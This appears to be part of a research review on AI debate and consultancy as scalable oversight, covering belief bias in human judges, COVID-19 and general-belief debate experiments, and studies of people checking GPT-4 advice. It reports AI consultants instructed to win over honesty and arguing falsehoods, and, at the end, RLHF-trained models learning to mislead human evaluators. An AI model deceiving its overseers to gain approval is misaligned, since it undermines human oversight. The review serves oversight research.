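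This result may not carry straight over to AI debate. Nyhan and Reifler had put their corrections inside news reports that presented two opposing sides, and they expected people to resist such corrections more than a plain statement of the right answer. In a debate, someone always disputes the correction. Wood and Porter's experiments may therefore slightly overstate how readily judges accept corrections, though they still make it hard to believe that corrections routinely backfire.

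Guess and Coppock randomly assigned people to read different sets of studies, which the 1979 experiment had not done, so they could estimate the effect of each additional study. Participants read two studies finding that the death penalty deters crime, two finding that it doesn't, one of each, or another combination, some of which included studies with no clear result. On a seven-point scale, each study that found deterrence raised belief in it by 0.30 among liberals and 0.11 among conservatives. Each study that found none lowered belief by 0.18 among liberals and 0.50 among conservatives. Conservatives started with more belief in deterrence, so if anything both groups responded more to evidence against their views. The sample included only 121 conservatives, so that difference could be noise, but it is the opposite of what a backfire effect would produce.

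Guess and Coppock saw much the same with videos about the minimum wage. Videos in favour of raising it increased the hourly minimum that Democrats thought right by $1.51 and the one Republicans thought right by $0.80. Videos against raising it lowered those figures by $1.38 and $1.05 respectively. In a third experiment, on gun control, the evidence had little effect on anybody. The only hint of backlash came from people who said the issue was unimportant to them, the group in which backlash should be least likely according to the theory, and it disappeared after Guess and Coppock adjusted for the number of comparisons.

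Parallel updating means that people with opposed views move in the same direction by roughly similar amounts. This is good news for correction, but the movements were small, and people can move toward the truth without reaching it. If Tom weighs a piece of evidence perfectly and his confidence in the correct answer rises from 0.20 to 0.33, he still gives the wrong answer and adds nothing to the correction rate.

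The other qualification is that beliefs about whether the death penalty deters crime moved more than attitudes to the death penalty itself. Among liberals, a study reporting a deterrent effect raised belief in deterrence by 0.30 but support for capital punishment by only 0.01. That is reasonable for someone who opposes executions because of values unrelated to crime rates. But it means an assistant can fully correct a judge's factual beliefs without changing the judge's verdict on the larger question.

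### Bias or a different starting point

People do rate welcome evidence more highly, but most of these experiments can't show whether wishes or prior beliefs are responsible. Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, use party politics to explain the problem. Researchers often sort participants by party and treat any difference between Democrats and Republicans as evidence of party loyalty. Yet Democrats and Republicans also hold different factual beliefs, for reasons that include upbringing, experience and whom they trust. Party doesn't fully predict those beliefs. In one survey they cite, 53 per cent of conservative Republicans thought human activity contributed at least somewhat to global warming, and 8 per cent of moderate Democrats thought it did not. Unless experimenters measure those beliefs, an effect of belief will look like an effect of party. Earlier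 work found that sophisticated reasoners no longer appeared more partisan than others once researchers accounted for people's beliefs about the climate.

Bago and colleagues then tested how thinking affects people's judgments. They recruited Americans to read six short arguments, half saying that humans are warming the climate and half saying the opposite. Some participants had to remember a pattern of dots while reading and had 28 seconds to respond, which left little room for reflection. The others could take as long as they liked. Extra thinking brought people's judgments closer to their prior beliefs about the climate. Once Bago and colleagues allowed for those beliefs, participants with time to think were no more partisan than the others, though they should have been if people use reasoning to defend their party.

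That result refutes one criticism of how people judge arguments, but they can still judge badly, because someone who checks a sound argument against false beliefs will still reject it. More time is unlikely to fix this, and judges would need help with the beliefs they check arguments against.

In *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, Benoît and Dubra (2016) argue that people can evaluate the same evidence without bias and still move in opposite directions, as reported in 1979. This can happen when they disagree about a background fact that determines what the evidence means.

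Suppose the city publishes a report saying that serious injuries fell by a quarter, with no comparison to other cities. Ruth and Tom agree on how two kinds of statistics office would behave. A routine office publishes the raw figure whenever injuries fall. It would issue this report with probability 0.8 if the speed limit worked and 0.4 if it didn't, so the report is evidence that the limit worked. A selective office would include the comparison if it were favourable. It would issue the figure alone with probability 0.2 if the limit worked and 0.6 if it didn't, so the same report from this office is evidence that the limit didn't work.

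Ruth and Tom both follow Bayes' rule exactly. Ruth is 90 per cent sure that the office is routine. For her, the probability of seeing this report is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 if the limit worked, and 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.42 if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 1.8, so her probability that the limit worked rises from 0.80 to 0.88. Tom is 90 per cent sure that the office is selective. For him, the same two probabilities are 0.26 and 0.58, a ratio of about 0.45, so his probability that the limit worked falls from 0.20 to 0.10.

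Evidence that the office publishes the same table every year, whether the results are good or bad, would help Tom, but a lecture on bias or another reading of the report would not. If that evidence fully convinced him, the report would become evidence for the claim, and his probability for the claim would rise from 0.20 to 0.33. A debater who only repeats the headline figure will keep moving his estimate in the wrong direction.

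### Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

Rational disagreement of this sort can explain a good deal, but it doesn't easily explain the results of some recent experiments on how people rate arguments. *People struggle to separate argument quality from their own political opinions* (Hedrih, 2025) describes three of these experiments, by Calvin Deans-Browne and Henrik Singmann of University College London. Participants said how strongly they believed eight political claims, such as that abortion should be legal in the United States, and then rated the quality of an argument about each. The good arguments offered statistics or a causal explanation, while the bad ones restated the claim or appealed to tradition, popularity or a famous name.

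Participants rated good arguments higher than bad ones, but agreement with the conclusion affected their ratings roughly three times as much as the quality of the argument. To test whether asking for beliefs first had encouraged people to use them, Deans-Browne and Singmann had half the participants in the second experiment rate the arguments before stating their beliefs. The order made no apparent difference.

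In the third and most telling experiment, the researchers wrote an argument for each topic in which some sentences supported the conclusion and others opposed it. They then rearranged essentially the same sentences to end in the opposite conclusion. Left- and right-leaning participants each preferred the version whose conclusion matched their politics. Disagreement about the evidence can't easily explain this, since both versions contained the same evidence.

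The figure of three should not be taken too literally, because it depends on how bad the bad arguments were. Worse ones would have made quality look more important. *Inconsistent Arguments are Perceived as Better Than Appeals to Authority* (Deans-Browne, Băitanu and colleagues, 2024) reports a ratio of about 2.5 from an earlier version of the task. That version also gave no sign that people are worse at telling good arguments from bad ones when they dislike the conclusion. Belief seems to raise people's ratings of arguments for the side they favour more than it weakens their ability to judge quality.

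If judges overrate arguments for their own view, the form of the comparison matters a great deal. When a judge compares two debaters on opposite sides, the bias helps only one of them, so a mediocre argument for the judge's view can beat a good one against it. If both arguments support the same conclusion, the bias applies to both and should largely cancel out. This is a prediction, since nobody in these experiments judged an AI debate, but it suggests that picking a winner is harder for a biased judge than it looks.

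People are also worse at noticing falsehoods that suit their beliefs. In *More than true or false*, Abendroth and Richter (2026) asked people to judge true and false claims on both sides of scientific controversies, such as the false claim that German biomass could already meet the country's whole demand for fuel. Participants wrongly accepted more false claims when the claims suited their beliefs, and took longer to reject them when they did answer correctly. In another task, people read a statement word by word and only had to say whether the last word was spelled correctly. A "yes" normally takes longer after a false statement, apparently because readers automatically notice that something is wrong. When the claims suited readers' beliefs, response times did not differ significantly between true and false ones. The bias persisted in a further experiment with 226 people that took account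 of what they already knew. Svedholm-Häkkinen and Hietanen, in *On being drawn to different types of arguments*, similarly found that 249 people made more errors when an argument's strength conflicted with their beliefs.

A critique could help here by naming a fault the judge would otherwise miss. But the way an assistant writes could also make the problem worse. In *Information Easiness Affects Non-experts' Evaluation of Scientific Claims*, Scharrer, Bromme and Stadtler (2021) gave 43 students who were convinced of human-caused climate change some texts in plain language and others full of technical terms. Plain wording influenced their judgment only of claims that matched their existing beliefs. The study was small and covered people on one side of one issue, but if the result generalises, fluent assistance will be most persuasive when it supports what the judge already believes.

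### What a judge's ratings can hide

Beliefs distort people's ratings of arguments more reliably than they stop people from changing their minds. Greitemeyer's students gave the study they disliked a lower rating but still shifted their views toward it. *When and why do people act on flawed science?* describes an experiment that found the reverse. People rated the evidence for taking exams in a tidy classroom lower than the evidence for exercising while learning, and noticed more flaws in it, but were still more willing to adopt the tidy classroom.

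When an experimenter tests whether assistance works, asking the judge which side argued better will mostly reveal the judge's prior belief. Asking how likely the claim is to be true, before and after the debate, is a better way to tell whether the judge's belief changed. The two questions may give opposite impressions of the same debate, and the choice between them matters just as much in a scheme that trains debaters on the judge's verdicts.

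People who respond to evidence can also be misled by false evidence. In Guess and Coppock's gun-control experiment, some participants read that a study had found fewer shootings in states with stricter laws, and others read that the same study had found more. In the death penalty experiment, both liberals and conservatives shifted toward the findings of invented research.

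## Debate experiments in which judges' beliefs were measured

Early debate experiments reveal little about prior beliefs, because most asked about stories the judges had never read. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues found no benefit from debate in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), or in a follow-up with two turns. Debate looked better when the debaters had the full story and the judge did not. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 84 per cent of the time after debates and 74 per cent after consultancy. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), and their human judges were right 88 per cent of the time. Kenton and colleagues used AI judges and found that debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone unless the debaters had information the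 judge lacked. None of these researchers sorted judges by their prior beliefs.

Two later teams measured judges' beliefs by asking them which answer was true before and after the assistance, so correction and loss rates can be calculated directly from their data. Rahman and colleagues recruited people with opposing views about COVID-19, and Carro and colleagues wrote questions that people would tend to answer from a broader belief. In both experiments, debate and consultancy corrected about the same share of mistakes. Debate did better mainly because fewer judges abandoned right answers.

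### Judges with opposing views about COVID-19

Rahman and colleagues surveyed 650 people in the United States and chose 68 as judges. Half held mainstream views about COVID-19, and half were sceptics who thought that the virus was man-made and that masks and vaccines were ineffective. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. One was that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure, and another was that "stealth transmissions" play only a minor role in the spread of the disease.

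A judge first marked a claim true or false and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Then, for three rounds, either two copies of the model GPT-4o argued opposite sides or a single copy argued as a consultant. The judge could question the AI systems, and then answered again. The consultant was told that winning mattered more than complete honesty. The AI systems could cite web pages, including misinformation, but the judges could not open the pages.

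There were 448 sessions each of debate and consultancy. Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with debate and fell slightly with consultancy, from 61.4 to 60.0 per cent. Rahman and colleagues emphasise an advantage of 15.2 points for debate among mainstream judges. That figure compares accuracy after debate with accuracy after consultancy, so about half of it comes from the drop in accuracy under consultancy. Debate raised these judges' accuracy by 6.9 points, from 64.2 to 71.1 per cent, and consultancy lowered it by 7.5, from 63.4 to 55.9. The sceptics improved under both procedures, from 62.0 to 69.0 per cent with debate and from 59.3 to 64.3 with consultancy. The gap of 4.7 points between their final scores could easily be chance, which alone would produce a gap that large about one time in five (p = 0.2).

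Converting the published percentages back into numbers of sessions shows where the judges gained and lost accuracy.

| Judges and procedure | Wrong at first | Of these, right afterwards | Right at first | Of these, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream, debate | 83 | 36 (43%) | 149 | 20 (13%) |
| Mainstream, consultancy | 83 | 35 (42%) | 144 | 52 (36%) |
| Sceptical, debate | 82 | 38 (46%) | 134 | 23 (17%) |
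| Sceptical, consultancy | 90 | 44 (49%) | 131 | 33 (25%) |

Mainstream judges went from wrong to right in about 15 per cent of debates and almost exactly the same share of consultancies, but they went from right to wrong in 8.6 per cent of debates and 22.9 per cent of consultancies. For both belief groups together, the correction rate was 45 per cent under debate and 46 per cent under consultancy, while the loss rate was 15 per cent under debate and 31 per cent under consultancy.

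The correction rates for debate and consultancy match partly by coincidence. A mistaken judge always hears both sides in a debate but only one in consultancy. When the consultant argued for the truth, 62 of 83 mistaken judges (75 per cent) changed their answer. When it argued for the judge's wrong answer, only 17 of 90 (19 per cent) did. The average of those two groups happens to be close to the rate for debate.

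A true argument changed mistaken judges' answers 75 per cent of the time when unopposed and 45 per cent in debate. A false argument changed right answers 51 per cent of the time when unopposed and 15 per cent in debate. Opposition made both kinds of argument less persuasive, but it weakened the false argument more. This fits Irving and colleagues' hypothesis that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

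The honest debaters may also have had better material. Rahman and colleagues found plenty of accurate web pages for the AI systems to cite, but often had to search unreliable sites deliberately to find misinformation. The debaters also argued mostly with evidence. Two AI models that classified the arguments agreed that the debaters had presented conflicting evidence on about 67 per cent of claims, compared with 43 to 56 per cent for the consultants. Stories and attempts to build rapport were rare. The true side might have less of an advantage on questions where many respectable-looking sources support the false one.

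Consultancy also looks worse here than an ordinary adviser might, because the consultant was wrong half the time. Judges finished at 84 per cent accuracy when the consultant argued for the truth and 37 per cent when the consultant argued for a falsehood, compared with 70 per cent for debate. If judges reacted in the same way to an adviser that chose its own side, the adviser would need to be right about 70 per cent of the time to match debate.

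### Resistance or compliance

Rahman and colleagues write that a consultant's disagreement with the judge "frequently triggers resistance". Their table of agreeing and disagreeing consultants suggests otherwise.

| Consultant's position | Sessions | Judge changed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the judge and was right | 83 | 75% |
| Disagreed with the judge and was wrong | 140 | 51% |
| Agreed with the judge and was right | 135 | 10% |
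| Agreed with the judge and was wrong | 90 | 19% |

Dissenting consultants changed the judge's answer in 60 per cent of sessions overall, and agreeing consultants in 14 per cent. Accuracy fell from 62.8 to 58.7 per cent in the sessions with a dissenting consultant because judges changed their answers too easily. Judges had usually been right at the start, so a dissenting consultant was usually wrong, and half of the judges who faced a wrong dissenting consultant gave up a right answer.

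Both groups of judges gave way to a dissenting consultant more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the sceptics were better at telling the difference. They followed it in 72 per cent of sessions when it was right and 39 per cent when it was wrong, compared with 78 and 61 per cent for mainstream judges. The cause of this difference is unclear, but it explains why the sceptics gained from consultancy while the mainstream judges lost.

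Amplification is easier to find in sessions where the consultant supported a judge's mistake. The judge stayed wrong in 73 of those 90 sessions. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after consultancy also became 20 points more confident on average, which is another sign of amplification. The equivalent rise in debate was about 10 points, so hearing both sides reduced this effect but did not remove it.

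Calibration, meaning how well confidence matches accuracy, shows a similar contrast. Rahman and colleagues measured it with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a person's stated probability and what turned out to be true, so lower is better. Debate improved the judges' score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, higher than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every claim a 50 per cent probability.

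### Weaknesses in the COVID-19 comparison

All 68 judges did the consultancy sessions first. Rahman and colleagues then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring people who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a selected group with practice at the task. Accuracy before any assistance was 63.2 per cent in the debate sessions and 61.4 per cent in the consultancy sessions, so the debate judges hardly knew more about the claims. But they may have been better at weighing arguments, which would make them less likely to abandon a right answer. Comparing the same 51 people across both procedures would remove the effect of selection, though not of practice.

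The improvement after debate is less vulnerable to this objection because it compares judges with themselves. Random changes of answer can't easily explain it either, since these judges corrected 45 per cent of their wrong answers and abandoned only 15 per cent of their right ones. The result may still apply only to fairly careful judges, and 448 sessions from 51 people provide less information than 448 sessions from different people would.

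The NeurIPS version of the study adds human judgments of claims about climate change. In it, Rahman and colleagues report that debate beat consultancy by 4 to 10 per cent across the two subjects. The advantage on COVID-19 was 10 points, so the lower figure is presumably for climate. Finding an advantage on both subjects makes the direction of the result more credible, though the effect may be less than half as large on a different subject.

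A more basic limitation is that the sceptics were hardly more mistaken than mainstream judges about the claims being debated. In the debate sessions, mainstream judges began at 64.2 per cent and sceptics at 62.0. One claim was that the ability to fly had allowed bats to evolve protection against viruses. Someone who thinks COVID-19 came from a laboratory could accept or reject that claim, and could change their answer without becoming any less sceptical.

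The belief groups differed in accuracy by only about two points both before and after the debates, which gives little support to Rahman and colleagues' further suggestion that debate equalises performance across the groups. In a statistical model that allowed for each person judging several claims, the two groups did not differ significantly in how they responded to the two procedures (p = 0.13). The groups could also have reached similar accuracy while disagreeing about individual claims. The experiment therefore shows how people with strong views about a subject judge specific questions within it, but provides little evidence on whether debate can correct those views.

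### Questions that follow from a general belief

Carro and colleagues avoided this problem by making the general belief relevant to the specific answer. They chose ten scientific and technological topics, including supersonic aircraft, 3D-printed organs, controlled nuclear fusion and images of black holes. For each, they wrote one true and one false general statement, for example that scientists have or have not captured an image of a black hole. They then wrote ten pairs of specific statements that fitted the general ones. In the true statement of one black hole pair, the pandemic prevented astronomers from taking a new image of a particular black hole in 2020. In the false one, astronomers suspended their efforts that year, partly for lack of progress.

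Participants chose the general statement they believed, then one of the two specific statements, and rated their confidence. In the main debate condition, they read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, each of which had three turns of up to 100 words, and chose again. In the consultancy condition, they questioned one copy that argued for an assigned answer. Each person judged only one question, so nobody could bring practice or suspicion from an earlier session. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up, excluded those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly, and removed some responses at random so that roughly equal numbers of participants held true and false general beliefs.

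In one debate that the judges read, about American policy on supersonic flight, one debater argued that the United States had restricted a real market when it banned such flights in 1973, and pointed out that Concorde began carrying passengers in 1976. The other replied that "you cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist", but gave no specific evidence. A judge who believed that supersonic airliners had never flown would therefore have seen specific evidence against that belief and none for it.

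The general beliefs predicted people's answers imperfectly, matching 67 per cent of first answers across the human experiments. In the main debate condition, people with the true general belief were right 61.7 per cent of the time before the debate, and people with the false one 20.0 per cent. That gap of about 42 points makes this a much better test of correction than the COVID-19 claims, where the gap was 2.2 points.

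Accuracy rose significantly among the 92 people in the debate condition, from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent (p = 0.028). Among the 80 people in the consultancy condition, it fell from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent, which is no better than guessing. Yet consultancy raised people's average confidence by 16 points, from 57 to 73, compared with a rise of 10 points under debate.

### Whether a low starting point explains the gain

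The debate group started so low that even guessing again at random would have improved its score. Every other group of human judges in the study began between 50 and 52 per cent, which suggests that the debate group's low start was due to chance.

The correction and loss rates allow an estimate of how much the low start contributed. If the debate judges had started at 51.3 per cent, as the consultancy group did, and kept the same rates, they would have finished at about 63 per cent, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. If the consultancy judges had started at 41.3 per cent and kept their own rates, they would have gained about 6 points, and their consultants would have looked helpful.

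Better evidence comes from 232 people in two other conditions, who also read a debate and answered alone before joining a group discussion. Until the discussion, they were ordinary single judges. Their accuracy rose from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent in one condition and from 50.5 to 54.3 in the other. The same procedure thus produced gains of 16, 11 and 4 points in three groups of about a hundred people each. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose from 48.5 to 58.6 per cent. This gain of about 10 points is a more believable estimate than 16, and it is still larger than the 7 points in the COVID-19 experiment.

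| Judges | Wrong at first | Of these, right afterwards | Right at first | Of these, wrong afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main debate condition (92) | 54 | 19 (35%) | 38 | 4 (11%) |
| Three debate conditions together (324) | 167 | 58 (35%) | 157 | 25 (16%) |
| Consultancy (80) | 39 | 16 (41%) | 41 | 18 (44%) |

The pattern resembles the one Rahman and colleagues found. Consultancy corrected at least as large a share of mistakes as debate did, but its judges abandoned far more of their right answers. The debate judges here were not selected for careful reasoning, so selection alone is less likely to explain why debate protected right answers in the COVID-19 experiment.

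### Whether debate beat consultancy

Carro and colleagues conclude that debate improves accuracy and consultancy does not, because the change in accuracy was statistically significant only for debate. This does not establish a significant difference between the two, since similar changes can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold.

The p-values in this paragraph are rough calculations from the published counts. Final accuracy was 57.6 per cent after debate and 48.8 per cent after consultancy, but chance could easily produce a gap of that size between groups this small (p is about 0.25). Including all 324 debate judges lowers p to about 0.11. The change in accuracy differs more clearly between the two original groups (p is about 0.03), but the debate group's low initial accuracy favours it in that comparison, and the p-value is not adjusted for the number of things tested. The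 difference between the loss rates of 11 and 44 per cent is much harder to attribute to chance (p is about 0.001).

This study provides suggestive evidence that debate leaves people more accurate than consultancy does. The COVID-19 experiment provides stronger evidence, although its comparison had the problem of selected judges. Both provide good evidence that debate helps people keep right answers when faced with a persuasive falsehood.

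### Whether false beliefs blocked correction

Judges' general beliefs did fairly little to stop them from correcting wrong answers. Among the 324 people who read a debate and answered alone, those with a false general belief corrected 33 per cent of their wrong answers, and those with a true one corrected 38 per cent. The gap in accuracy between the two groups shrank from 37 points to 26. Because the true answer always fitted the true general statement, this was also a gap in belief, so debate brought the groups' beliefs closer together. Both groups also became more accurate.

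Some of that convergence could come from people changing their answers more or less at random, which also brings groups closer together. One check is to count how many people whose first answer matched their general belief switched to the answer that conflicted with it. When the conflicting answer was true, 34 of 103 people switched (33 per cent). When it was false, 14 of 117 did (12 per cent). If people had switched at random, the two rates would have been equal. In consultancy the rates were 30 and 38 per cent, from much smaller numbers of people, so there was no sign that people there switched more often to true answers.

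The check is imperfect because someone who knows that supersonic airliners existed probably knows other things about aviation, which would make them harder to mislead. Even so, it is some of the clearest evidence that debate can persuade people of a truth that contradicts their beliefs, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that judges mainly use debate to confirm their views.

After reading a debate, people with a false general belief were still wrong more often than right, although their accuracy rose from 28 to 44 per cent. Training a model only on these judges' choices would therefore reward the false answer more often than the true one.

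Of the judges whose confidence was at least 85 after a debate, 75 per cent were right, compared with about 61 per cent of all the judges in that analysis. But just 28 per cent of judgments reached that level of confidence, so relying only on them would mean discarding most of the data.

### Whether correction carries over to related questions

A judge who learns that a statement is false may change only that one answer or also revise the belief behind it. Carro and colleagues tested this with another 89 people, who read a debate about one question and then answered a different question on the same topic. For instance, after the debate about American policy on supersonic flight, the new question might be about an accident in 2000. The true answer said that the accident involved a commercial flight, and the false one said that it involved a test flight showing such aircraft were not feasible.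 Someone now convinced that Concorde had carried passengers would have good reason to pick the true answer.

Accuracy rose from 50.6 per cent on the first question to 58.4 per cent on the related one. It rose from 31 to 48 per cent among people with a false general belief, and fell from 73 to 71 per cent among people with a true one. Debates that corrected the general belief would produce this pattern, because people who already held the true belief had nothing to revise.

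The evidence is still weak. Final accuracy was not significantly better than guessing, and the questions before and after the debate were different, so one set may have been easier. Part of Carro and colleagues' argument that the benefit transfers is that final accuracy was nearly the same whether people answered the debated question or a related one. But the uncertainty around that comparison runs from about 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other, a range that includes both perfect transfer and a complete failure to transfer. Asking people again about the general statement would have tested transfer more directly.

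### Firmly held mistakes

Neither experiment included judges with strong beliefs that also shaped their answers. Rahman and colleagues' participants had strong views about COVID-19, but those views hardly affected how well they answered. Carro and colleagues' participants were influenced by their beliefs, but the researchers deliberately chose unfamiliar topics, such as whether exascale computers exist, which few people care much about. Average confidence before the main debates was only 58 out of 100.

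In the COVID-19 experiment, judges corrected a smaller share of their wrong answers when they had been more confident in them. With debate, they corrected 62 per cent of wrong answers given with low confidence (below 40), 50 per cent of those given with moderate confidence, and 33 per cent of those given with high confidence (above 70). With consultancy, they corrected 54, 47 and 42 per cent. It is a little discouraging that debate did better than consultancy among unsure judges but worse among confident ones, although the differences between the two procedures were not significant at any confidence level. Carro and colleagues likewise found that people with low initial confidence gained about four points more from debate than people with high confidence, though that difference was not significant either.

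Confidence in an answer also differs from commitment to a cause. A person may be quite sure that men produce more antibodies than women and not care at all about being wrong. But changing their mind about whether vaccines work could mean admitting a serious mistake or disagreeing with friends.

Carro and colleagues explain that the subjects on which people hold the strongest beliefs often have no objectively correct answer, so a judge's accuracy can't be scored. But some do, such as whether vaccines or masks work. Rahman and colleagues had already found 34 people who thought that vaccines or masks did not work, and could have asked them to judge a debate on that question.

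## Critiques and single advisers

In the debate experiments, the consultants argued for whichever side the researchers assigned and were wrong half the time. An ordinary AI adviser gives its own best answer and is usually right. The judge of such an adviser has prior beliefs about both the subject and how far to trust the adviser, and on a technical question the belief about trust may matter more.

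### Checking an adviser that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom and gave each 48 hard questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Each had two possible answers. Participants first gave a probability for each answer. They then read an answer and reasoning from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and gave their probabilities again. Finally, they researched the question online for about 20 minutes, without other AI systems, and gave their probabilities a third time. GPT-4 was right on 36 of the 48 questions, but participants knew only that it was right most of the time.

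GPT-4 also gave about half of the participants six questions to guide their research, each marked as high, medium or low priority. One Lojban problem asked for a translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry", and the two options differed by a single word. The high-priority suggestions were sensibly to look up the two differing words. A low-priority one was to ask whether any nuance of Lojban idiom might affect the translation, and answering that could have taken the whole 20 minutes.

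The guidance didn't help. Participants who had it answered 73 per cent of questions correctly, compared with 74 per cent for those without it, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.19). Anyone who accepted every answer from GPT-4 would have scored 75 per cent. A rough calculation from the published spread of scores suggests that guidance is unlikely to have raised accuracy on these questions by more than about one percentage point. Among the first 67 participants, the guided group did significantly worse. Recchia and colleagues then changed the instructions and offered $15 for each right answer, and the two groups did not differ significantly among the remaining 39 participants.

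The spread of scores also suggests that people in the unguided group gave many of the same answers. If they had answered independently, each with a 74 per cent chance of being right on each question, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points, but the actual figure was 4. This would happen if most of them usually accepted what GPT-4 said, although some questions may just have been easy or hard for everybody.

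In the longer version of their study, Recchia and colleagues describe another ten people who researched the questions without AI help. They also averaged 73 per cent, but their scores ranged from 50 to 90, and the best two beat all 106 people in the main experiment. Ten people are too few to show much, and the researchers did not assign them at random. Still, GPT-4's answers may have added very little to what people could find for themselves, and may even have lowered the scores of those who were best at research.

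### Why finding nothing wrong raised confidence

On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, participants became more confident in its answer after reading it, and more confident still after trying to check it. Checking was somewhat informative, since they moved toward its wrong answers less than toward its right ones, but their average confidence in the wrong answers should have fallen.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every answer makes six claims. All six are true in a right answer, and one is false in a wrong answer. A judge who starts out 75 per cent confident that an answer is right checks three randomly chosen claims without error. If the answer is wrong, she has a 50 per cent chance of finding the false claim, and her confidence then drops to zero. If she finds three true claims instead, her confidence should rise to 86 per cent. A careful judge can therefore become surer of a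 particular wrong answer by chance, but her average confidence in wrong answers should fall, in this case from 75 per cent to 43 per cent.

Recchia and colleagues found from participants' written explanations that many treated the absence of a contradiction as support for the AI's answer. One, who had used all the suggested research questions and found nothing that disputed the answer, wrote, "The only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct." Another went through the suggestions to check whether the findings agreed with the AI's answer, and they did. A third couldn't understand the legal question and deferred to the AI because it was usually right.

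Recchia and colleagues suspect that people also treated each claim they confirmed as support for the conclusion. For example, a model may define a legal rule and list its exceptions correctly, but then apply the wrong exception. Someone who looks up the rule and its exceptions will find no errors in them, and may therefore trust the conclusion.

Good guidance would have directed people to the weak claim, but experts who reviewed the suggestions for the 12 wrong answers judged that, on average, only 39 per cent were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer. Even among suggestions that GPT-4 had marked as high priority, only 55 per cent were. The guided group moved as far toward GPT-4's wrong answers as the unguided group did, but less far toward its right answers, so the guidance made people more doubtful only when GPT-4 was right.

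Recchia and colleagues interpret the rise in confidence as confirmation bias. But GPT-4 may have tended to be wrong on questions where the web pages a layperson could find were also confusing or misleading. In that case, an unbiased researcher would have moved toward the wrong answer too. A larger group of people who researched the same questions without seeing GPT-4's answer would help separate the two explanations.

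### How hard it is to beat the adviser

In a preliminary experiment, Recchia and colleagues had 192 people each answer four questions on the same subjects after a conversation with GPT-3.5, an older model. These participants couldn't search the web. Half of them also saw GPT-3.5's arguments for both possible answers, which amounts to a debate with one turn per side.

| Share of answers that were right | Preliminary experiment | Main experiment |
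|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 75% | 75% |
| People without AI | 55% | 73% (ten people) |
| People with one adviser | 69% | 74% |
| People with one adviser and extra help | 73% (arguments for both answers) | 73% (research guidance) |

People who only talked to GPT-3.5 did significantly worse than if they had copied its direct answers. They noticed some of its mistakes, but not enough. Each participant faced three questions that GPT-3.5 had answered correctly when the researchers asked it directly, and one it had got wrong. Across both groups, participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong, or 38 per cent. The published accuracy implies that they also wrongly answered about 18 per cent of the questions it had got right.

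They were thus about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. But right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one, so to be more accurate than the model they needed to be more than three times as likely. With a model that is right 90 per cent of the time, they would need to be more than nine times as likely. As advisers improve, judges whose skill stays the same will therefore fall further behind what they would achieve by accepting every answer.

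People who saw arguments for both answers moved less toward GPT-3.5's answer than the other group did. They were also significantly more accurate when that answer was wrong, with no matching loss of accuracy when it was right. This is the study's most encouraging result and suggests that the arguments helped, but the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. The overall difference in accuracy between the two groups, 73 against 69 per cent, was not significant.

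Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone reached the right answer despite the model's earlier mistake. In 20 of them, GPT-3.5 gave the right answer this time. In 40, the participant caught it contradicting itself, pieced the answer together from several lines of questioning, or both. Catching contradictions would not work against a model that is consistently mistaken or is good at deception.

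In an earlier experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) got much more encouraging results. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* found that people who chatted with an unreliable model substantially outperformed both the model and their own unaided efforts. The questions came from MMLU, which tests factual knowledge in many subjects, and from a set about long stories that participants had no time to read in full.

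Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted the messages. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and they were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If careful questioning had produced the gains, longer conversations might have led to more accurate answers. The pattern is consistent with participants answering the questions they knew and otherwise deferring to the model.

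Message counts are weak evidence for this, because a hard question tends to produce both a long conversation and a wrong answer, even when the conversation helps. The reanalysis also challenges only half of the original result. On the story questions, conversation length had no significant relationship with accuracy, and participants could hardly have known the answers beforehand, so something else must explain why they beat the model.

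In a review cited by Recchia and colleagues, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone found that across 106 experiments, people and AI systems working together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI, but scalable oversight methods are meant for cases where the AI knows more.

Recchia and colleagues say their null results reveal little about the prospects of scalable oversight in general. They tested two simple kinds of help, using laypeople on two-answer questions in specialised fields, and did not test a debate with several turns. The research guidance was mediocre, and paid participants may have varied in how hard they tried. However, they knew of no published experiment with human judges in which any scalable oversight method had beaten an up-to-date AI adviser that chose its own answers. The human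 experiments that favour debate compare it with consultants who are wrong half the time.

### Critiques as a way to catch errors

Training can make an adviser's mistakes harder to catch. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), people had three to ten minutes to decide whether a model's answers were correct. After the model was trained on human feedback, the rate at which people approved wrong answers rose by 24.1 per cent on questions about stories and 18.3 per cent on programming problems, though the model had become no better at either task. The training rewarded answers that people approved, including convincing wrong ones, although nobody had trained the model to deceive.

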